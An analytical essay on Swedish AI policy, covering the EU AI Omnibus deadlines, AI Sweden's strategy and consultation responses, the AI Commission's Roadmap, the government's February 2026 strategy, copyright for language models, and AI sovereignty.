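Like many other countries, Sweden appointed its authorities late. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, most member states had not yet appointed theirs, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were missing. Finansdepartementet's *Omnibus VII; regelförenklingar på det digitala området* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted flexible starting dates. The high-risk rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards or other support were available, subject to two final deadlines.

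The Parliament and the Council kept the final dates and made them fixed. They reached a deal in May 2026, and the Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, according to Europaparlamentet's *Förenkling av genomförandet av de harmoniserade reglerna om artificiell intelligens* (2026). The text entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

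| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Supervision has therefore begun with transparency. Colliander (2026) reported in *AI-lagen träder i kraft* that Swedish companies risk fines of up to 15 million euros if they fail to label AI and chatbots as required. In reality, the high-risk rules would not apply to the municipality in the example until December 2027, but the GDPR would apply from the first day of the test.

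The EU also changed the deadline for getting the national sandbox running and simplified testing. According to the European Parliament and Council, a sandbox project that includes real-world tests now needs only one combined plan. Manufacturers of regulated products may also test high-risk AI in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Deployers as well as providers may process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect bias, so the municipality could check for itself whether the system treated people differently based on ethnic origin.

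The EU reduced double regulation of products, but unevenly. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may limit individual requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

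AI Sweden used industrial machines as an example when it argued against double checks in 2022, so the change for machinery gives it part of what it wanted. Many others had asked for the same thing. In *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness*, Sand, TechSverige's industrial policy expert, names Ericsson, Siemens, TechSverige and the European association Digitaleurope among those who warned against overregulation. He gives particular credit to the Swedish MEP Arba Kokalari. He welcomed the deal but regretted that the situation was still unclear for medical technology and radio equipment.

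In February 2026, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise called the proposal a step in the right direction but said that extensive obstacles to innovation remained. It still wanted technology-neutral rules. The Swedish government also welcomed the proposal's aims, as long as simplification did not sacrifice central goals such as privacy.

AI Sweden submitted its response on SOU 2025:101 three months after the Commission proposed the omnibus, but did not mention the proposal in it. The response was about supervision in Sweden, so the omission is not evidence that AI Sweden supported or opposed the proposal.

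### AI Sweden's approach to safety

In its 2024 strategy, AI Sweden adopted the principle that Sweden ensures responsible use of AI through active experimentation. Its support for sandboxes fits this principle, because sandboxes let organisations find faults under an authority's supervision while few people are affected.

LeakPro, an AI Sweden project, applies the same idea to privacy. It measures whether AI models leak sensitive data, which can happen even when nobody has access to the data itself. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease and then shares the model. An outsider who already has some information about a person can enter it into the model and study the response. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so an unusually confident response suggests that the person was in the training data and therefore has the disease.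 If the hospital tries this attack, called a membership inference attack, before releasing the model, it can estimate the risk and decide whether to retrain the model or restrict access.

A test of this kind gives better evidence that the data are safe than a written assurance does. But it covers only known attacks, and a model that resists them may fail against a new one. Experimentation in general is a better safeguard against harm that shows up early and can be repaired than against harm that is irreversible or appears only when millions of people use a system.

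In its response of February 2026, AI Sweden named the risks of legal uncertainty, inconsistent practice and the burden on sandbox participants. It did not discuss bias, personal privacy or extreme risks such as loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The paper's subject explains much of this, because the Commission is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones. The Swedish authorities deal with such models mainly when another company builds a system on them.

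## AI Sweden and the making of a national AI strategy

The Swedish government adopted a national approach to AI in 2018 and had not replaced it by April 2024, when AI Sweden published its own proposal, *An AI Strategy for Sweden*.

### Adoption before research

AI Sweden argued that a country benefits from AI when companies and public bodies use it, so Sweden should fund adoption first. Powerful AI is already on sale or free to download. Organisations' data, such as a hospital's patient records or a manufacturer's machine logs, usually belong to them alone. Using AI on such data therefore creates value that competitors cannot easily copy.

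AI Sweden also saw reasons to hurry. Companies that use AI well attract more skilled people and invest more, so other companies fall further behind. The population is ageing, and without new technology the welfare sector would need a large share of all new graduates.

Its warning example was Canada, which had invested early in research and talent and now had to pay for adoption as well or lag behind. But Taiwan News lists Canada among the top ten countries in a later edition of the Global AI Index, well above Sweden, which weakens the example. The Wallenberg programme was already paying for research in Sweden, so the argument is more convincing as advice on how to spend public money when a private foundation supports research.

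The strategy has six main principles:

- Help the organisations that are furthest ahead, on condition that they share what they learn.
- Learn from the leading countries and companies abroad.
- Invest in skills everywhere, and make it easier for foreign specialists to come and stay.
- Pay jointly for resources that many can use, such as computing, language models and ways of sharing data.
- Reward collaboration, because few of Sweden's regions, municipalities and agencies can build AI systems alone.
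- Use AI responsibly.

AI Sweden did not attach a budget to these principles or say which authority should carry them out. It ended with questions for decision-makers, including whether the government needed a long-term national task force, and a year later it was demanding one.

### The top-ten target

AI Sweden proposed three groups of indicators to track Sweden's progress. *Enablers* are the conditions for using AI, such as skilled people and computing power. *Investments* cover spending by the government, companies and public bodies. *Use and value creation* covers what organisations do with AI and what they gain from it. AI Sweden admitted that few established measures existed for the third group and suggested counting deployed AI models and employees with access to AI tools.

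It also set a target of reaching the top ten in the Global AI Index by 2025. AI Sweden itself noted that this index mainly measures enablers. The only target with a date therefore had little to do with the value the strategy was supposed to create.

The AI Commission later chose the same index for its own targets.

| Area of the index | Sweden's rank, 2023 | Sweden's rank, 2024 | AI Commission's target for 2030 |
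|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 17 | 25 | Top 10 |
| Government strategy | 44 | 57 | Top 10 |
| Development | 17 | 30 | Top 10 |
| Infrastructure | 21 | 21 | Top 10 |
| Research | 13 | 19 | Top 5 |
| Commercial activity | 16 | 18 | Top 5 |
| Talent | 15 | 15 | Top 10 |
| Operating environment | 2 | 5 | Top 5 |

Sweden's fall in the index in 2024 came partly from a new method, which made less allowance for the size of countries and so pushed small ones down. But the AI Commission (2024) pointed out that Denmark fell six places and Finland five, while Sweden, which is larger than both, fell eight. In the Swedish Chamber's *Exclusive Interview with Martin Svensson, Managing Director, AI Sweden*, Svensson, who then held that post, used the fall to argue for more investment without mentioning the new method.

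Sweden later climbed back to 19th place, according to Sylvia Schwaag Serger, president of the engineering academy IVA and a member of the AI Commission. It still missed AI Sweden's target by nine places. Schwaag Serger noted that Swedish businesses had invested 40 billion kronor in AI in 2024, but she thought the government's efforts still lagged far behind those of many other countries. The government had not yet presented its new strategy, so the strategy cannot explain the rise.

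The ranking for government strategy is a particularly poor guide. A country gets points for having a strategy, earmarked money and an AI minister, and for getting its leader to sign the strategy. Saudi Arabia came first in 2024. Switzerland came 64th, mainly because the index did not count its short strategy as a full one, yet it was 12th overall. AI Sweden correctly noted in 2024 that adopting a national strategy would raise Sweden's position significantly, but a government can gain those points without anyone using AI.

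### The AI Commission and its Roadmap

Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chairman of Volvo, led the AI Commission, and Svensson was one of the ten other members. The commission held more than 200 meetings with companies, authorities and others. It had until July 2025 but delivered the Roadmap in November 2024 because it considered the decisions urgent.

The Roadmap contains 75 proposals at an estimated cost of 16.7 billion kronor over ten years. Three of them matter most for AI Sweden's later demands:

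- **A task force in the Prime Minister's Office.** A state secretary, the political official just below a minister, would lead it. It would prepare a national strategy and check each year that the ministries carried it out. The AI Commission wanted 35 million kronor a year for the task force and an evaluation after five years to decide whether it was still necessary.
- **An AI workshop for the public sector.** Authorities, regions and municipalities would share computing, data and finished AI services, and a team of experts would help those without specialists of their own. The estimated cost was 2.1 billion kronor over five years.
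- **Easier data sharing.** The law on official secrets protects individuals even when one authority wants information from another. The AI Commission wanted an inquiry into reversing this main rule, so that authorities could normally exchange information.

Research would receive the most money, about 6.5 billion kronor or almost 40 per cent of the total, for centres of excellence, schools for 600 doctoral students and various research posts. Svensson put his name to the Roadmap seven months after AI Sweden had argued for adoption first, so he evidently did not decide its priorities alone.

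In AI Sweden's *The Swedish Government's AI Commission submits its final report* (2024), he called the inquiry an important stepping stone and welcomed more investment in AI adoption.

### AI Sweden's response of June 2025

AI Sweden responded to the government's consultation on the Roadmap on 3 June 2025. Its managing director, Svensson, had co-written the Roadmap and was the first of the eight people who signed the response. *Remissvar för SOU 2022:12 AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025) does not mention his seat on the AI Commission, although AI Sweden had been open about it in its news. The government asks for consultation responses partly to get an outside view, which AI Sweden could not fully provide here. Its praise for the Roadmap therefore carries little weight, and the changes it asked for are more interesting.

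AI Sweden wanted the task force to be permanent, with expert staff, a budget and a direct link to a group of state secretaries. The AI Commission had treated the task force as an exceptional measure, comparing it to a hospital that goes into a state of emergency, but AI Sweden expected the need to last. A permanent unit can attract specialists who would not leave a good job for a temporary one, but it is hard to close if it achieves little. AI Sweden could have kept the evaluation after five years, which would have been a useful safeguard.

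On **research**, AI Sweden returned to its argument from 2024. It asked for centres built around practical uses alongside the academic ones, and wanted research funders to reward collaboration and practical benefit. Canada had served as a warning in 2024, but AI Sweden now also used a Canadian programme, Mitacs, as its model. In Mitacs, companies work with doctoral students and professors, and the state pays part of the cost.

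AI Sweden strongly supported the AI workshop, but asked for long-term funding and wanted it to build on existing organisations and projects instead of competing with them. It wanted computing power to come from a mix of cloud services and national capacity. It said Vinnova should share responsibility with the Swedish Research Council, so that small companies and public bodies would get access as well as universities.

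AI Sweden supported all the data-sharing proposals that it commented on, and asked for clearer rules, standard contracts and paid pilot projects. It described the current rules mainly as a source of uncertainty that holds back innovation. But the rules also protect people, such as a patient who tells a clinic about drug use and may not want the benefits agency to know. If the main rule changed, lawmakers would have to write exceptions for such cases, and AI Sweden did not discuss what these should be.

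AI Sweden twice named itself as a suitable channel. It suggested that the pilot projects could take place within the AI workshop and AI Sweden, and that the state should spread the use of AI through platforms such as these two. The centre has experience of such projects, but it was recommending spending that it could receive itself.

The AI Commission had also proposed an institute to research the security risks of AI, at a cost of 350 million kronor over ten years. AI Sweden limited its response to subjects where it had particular expertise and did not comment on the institute, although AI security is one of its fields.

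### What the critics said

In *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) objected to the Roadmap's assumptions. In *Question Zero for Explainability and Vice Versa*, Tucker (2026) defines Question Zero as whether to adopt an AI system at all.

The AI Commission wrote that AI is not the best solution to every problem, but it also wanted every government agency to report on its introduction of AI, and suggested special assignments for agencies that fell behind. An agency that had considered AI and sensibly decided against it could appear to have fallen behind. AI Sweden's indicators from 2024 have the same weakness. The number of deployed models goes up if a municipality buys an AI system to read a complicated form, but not if it simplifies the form instead, even though the residents may be better off. The critics' question would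 take little effort to ask, and both AI Sweden and the AI Commission could have built it into their proposals.

The Young Academy of Sweden, an organisation of younger researchers, shared the AI Commission's overall ambition but feared that politicians would steer research in too much detail. It wanted researchers to compete for all the money in open calls, on scientific quality alone, whereas AI Sweden wanted funders to reward practical use. The Young Academy also asked for academic experts in the proposed new bodies and for researchers to have a say in investments in data. Örebro universitet sided with the Young Academy. It asked for a significant share of the money to go to basic research, and preferred expanding the Wallenberg programme to building parallel structures.

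Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for state employees, attacked the reasoning behind the task force. Swedish ministers may not decide individual cases at the agencies, and the constitution protects municipal self-government. The union considered this model a guarantee of democracy and asked whether the AI Commission wanted to abolish it. This objection is overstated, because the task force would coordinate ministries and have no power over agencies' decisions. The union's complaint that the AI Commission should have used all its allotted time is more convincing. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, found gaps that more time might have filled and asked for a deeper assessment of the environmental effects.

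### The government's strategy of February 2026

The AI Commission had wanted a national strategy in spring 2025. The government presented one on 20 February 2026. It had already begun many of the measures, and the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy* states that the government adopted most of them in 2025.

*Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) sets the goal of making Sweden one of the world's top ten AI nations, without giving a date or naming an index. The OECD gives 2030 as the expected date. The government also wanted Sweden to lead the world in using AI in public administration.

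The table compares AI Sweden's demands from 2025 with the strategy and its action plan.

| AI Sweden's demand | The government's decision |
|---|---|
| Permanent task force in the Prime Minister's Office | Not included; two agencies support and follow up the strategy |
| AI workshop with long-term funding | Adopted; the Social Insurance Agency and the Tax Agency have received money to build it, and it should be fully operational in 2030 |
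| Computing for companies and public bodies as well as researchers | Part-funding of Mimer, an EU-backed computing centre in Linköping for companies and researchers; the AI workshop will serve the public sector |
| Vinnova to share responsibility for computing | Vinnova and the Swedish Research Council both receive money for Mimer |
| Clearer rules and pilot projects for data sharing | A new law on compatible data systems planned for 2026, and a guidance service; no pilot projects through AI Sweden |
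| Responsibility and money for Swedish language models | An assignment and more money for the National Library |
| Swedish part-funding of EU projects | Increased for the Digital Europe programme |

AI Sweden got much of what it had asked for, but most of this was already in the AI Commission's Roadmap. The Commission had named the two agencies that now run the AI workshop, and it described broad agreement among municipalities, regions and agencies on the need for shared infrastructure. The government also supports a Nordic-Baltic AI centre, which AI Sweden has helped lead. However, the government gave AI Sweden no task of its own in either document, and the security institute is missing too.

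The amounts are much smaller than the AI Commission had proposed. Schwaag Serger puts the announced investment in AI and data at 479 million kronor, about a sixth of what the Commission wanted for the first year. The comparison is rough, because some money for AI comes through broader research programmes. Under those programmes, the government plans to spend at least 100 million kronor a year on its version of the AI centres of excellence and doctoral schools that the Commission proposed, but the Commission had asked for 540 million.

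The Agency for Digital Government and PTS support the work and follow up on it every year. They can propose measures to the government but cannot give orders to a ministry.

AI Sweden (2026) replied the same day. Its policy director, Mikael Ljungblom, welcomed the goals but said that the measures so far "will not be enough to get us there". He repeated the call for a permanent central function in the Government Offices, inspired by Estonia. The function would follow developments in AI, create policy and make sure that the ministries carried it out.

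The action plan gives some support to this demand, because its measures come from at least eight ministries. For example, a region that wants to build a tool to summarise patient records in Swedish would depend on the health ministry for the rules on health data, the education ministry for the National Library's language models and the finance ministry for the AI workshop. If one ministry is late, the project has to wait. A central function with the prime minister's support could change that ministry's priorities, which neither of the two agencies can do.

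A central coordinating function would not be certain to succeed. The AI Commission found that earlier Swedish attempts to coordinate ministries had been difficult, and that they needed political support, clear direction and enough resources. Without these, a central function would only produce more meetings. Schwaag Serger has instead suggested a technology minister to coordinate education, labour market and industrial policy.

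### Language models and copyright

AI Sweden's case for AI sovereignty begins with copyright law. Language models learn from large amounts of text, and much of the Swedish text on the web is under copyright. In its 2025 response, AI Sweden wrote that the interpretation of European copyright law is so uncertain that nobody in Sweden can train a generative language model on Swedish web data without risking legal action.

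Swedish organisations therefore have to use foreign models, and they do not always know what data these models were trained on. AI Sweden called this a catch-22 in which Sweden risks becoming dependent on foreign technology but the law prevents it from developing an alternative. It feared foreign models would represent the Swedish language and conditions in Sweden poorly.

This is a claim about legal risk, and AI Sweden did not cite a court case or say that such training is illegal. It also left out authors and publishers, who may want payment or not want their texts used at all. It asked for a solution but did not propose a change in the law.

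The government chose a more specific route and wants to use collective licences, in which one agreement covers works by many rights holders. A developer could then train on a large collection without contacting every author. This would reduce the legal risk and could give authors some income, but small developers may not be able to afford the licence. The government also asked the National Library to examine the costs and copyright questions of using its language models more widely in the public sector, with a final report due by 1 June 2026. The National Archives received money to digitise more material for training.

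Besides GPT-SW3 and OpenEuroLLM, AI Sweden has worked with municipalities, regions and agencies on Svea, a digital assistant for the public sector. AI Sweden asked the state to fund Swedish language models and co-fund EU projects like OpenEuroLLM. The AI Commission had proposed a national coordinator for large language models but no separate budget for the role, and AI Sweden objected that coordination was not enough.

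### National capacity and foreign alliances

On 15 May 2026, four months before the parliamentary election, AI Sweden argued in the business newspaper Dagens Industri for pairing foreign technology with Swedish capacity. According to AI Sweden's *Sweden must strengthen sovereignty and strategic alliances in the AI era* (2026), only this combination gives the country real freedom of action. Ljungblom urged the parties hoping to govern after the election to give the matter the attention it needed.

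The two halves of this position can conflict, because money spent on a Swedish model can't be spent on a foreign one, which may well be better. The AI Commission had described the same dilemma in 2024. It said that Sweden should build up its own ability in key areas, but that its companies also need the latest technology, which usually comes from American platforms.

A municipality that uses an AI assistant in elderly care could rely on an American company's online service or run an open model on Swedish computers. The company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. With an open model, the municipality can keep the assistant running, but it may get worse answers and has to pay for maintenance. The foreign service is probably the better choice for drafting newsletters, since a few days without it would do little harm. For a system that staff need every night to plan home visits,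 a Swedish reserve may be worth the extra cost even if its model is less capable.

Such a reserve would still not make Sweden independent. The government's strategy also lists semiconductors, rare earth metals and software as things AI development depends on, and a language model trained in Sweden still needs chips from abroad.
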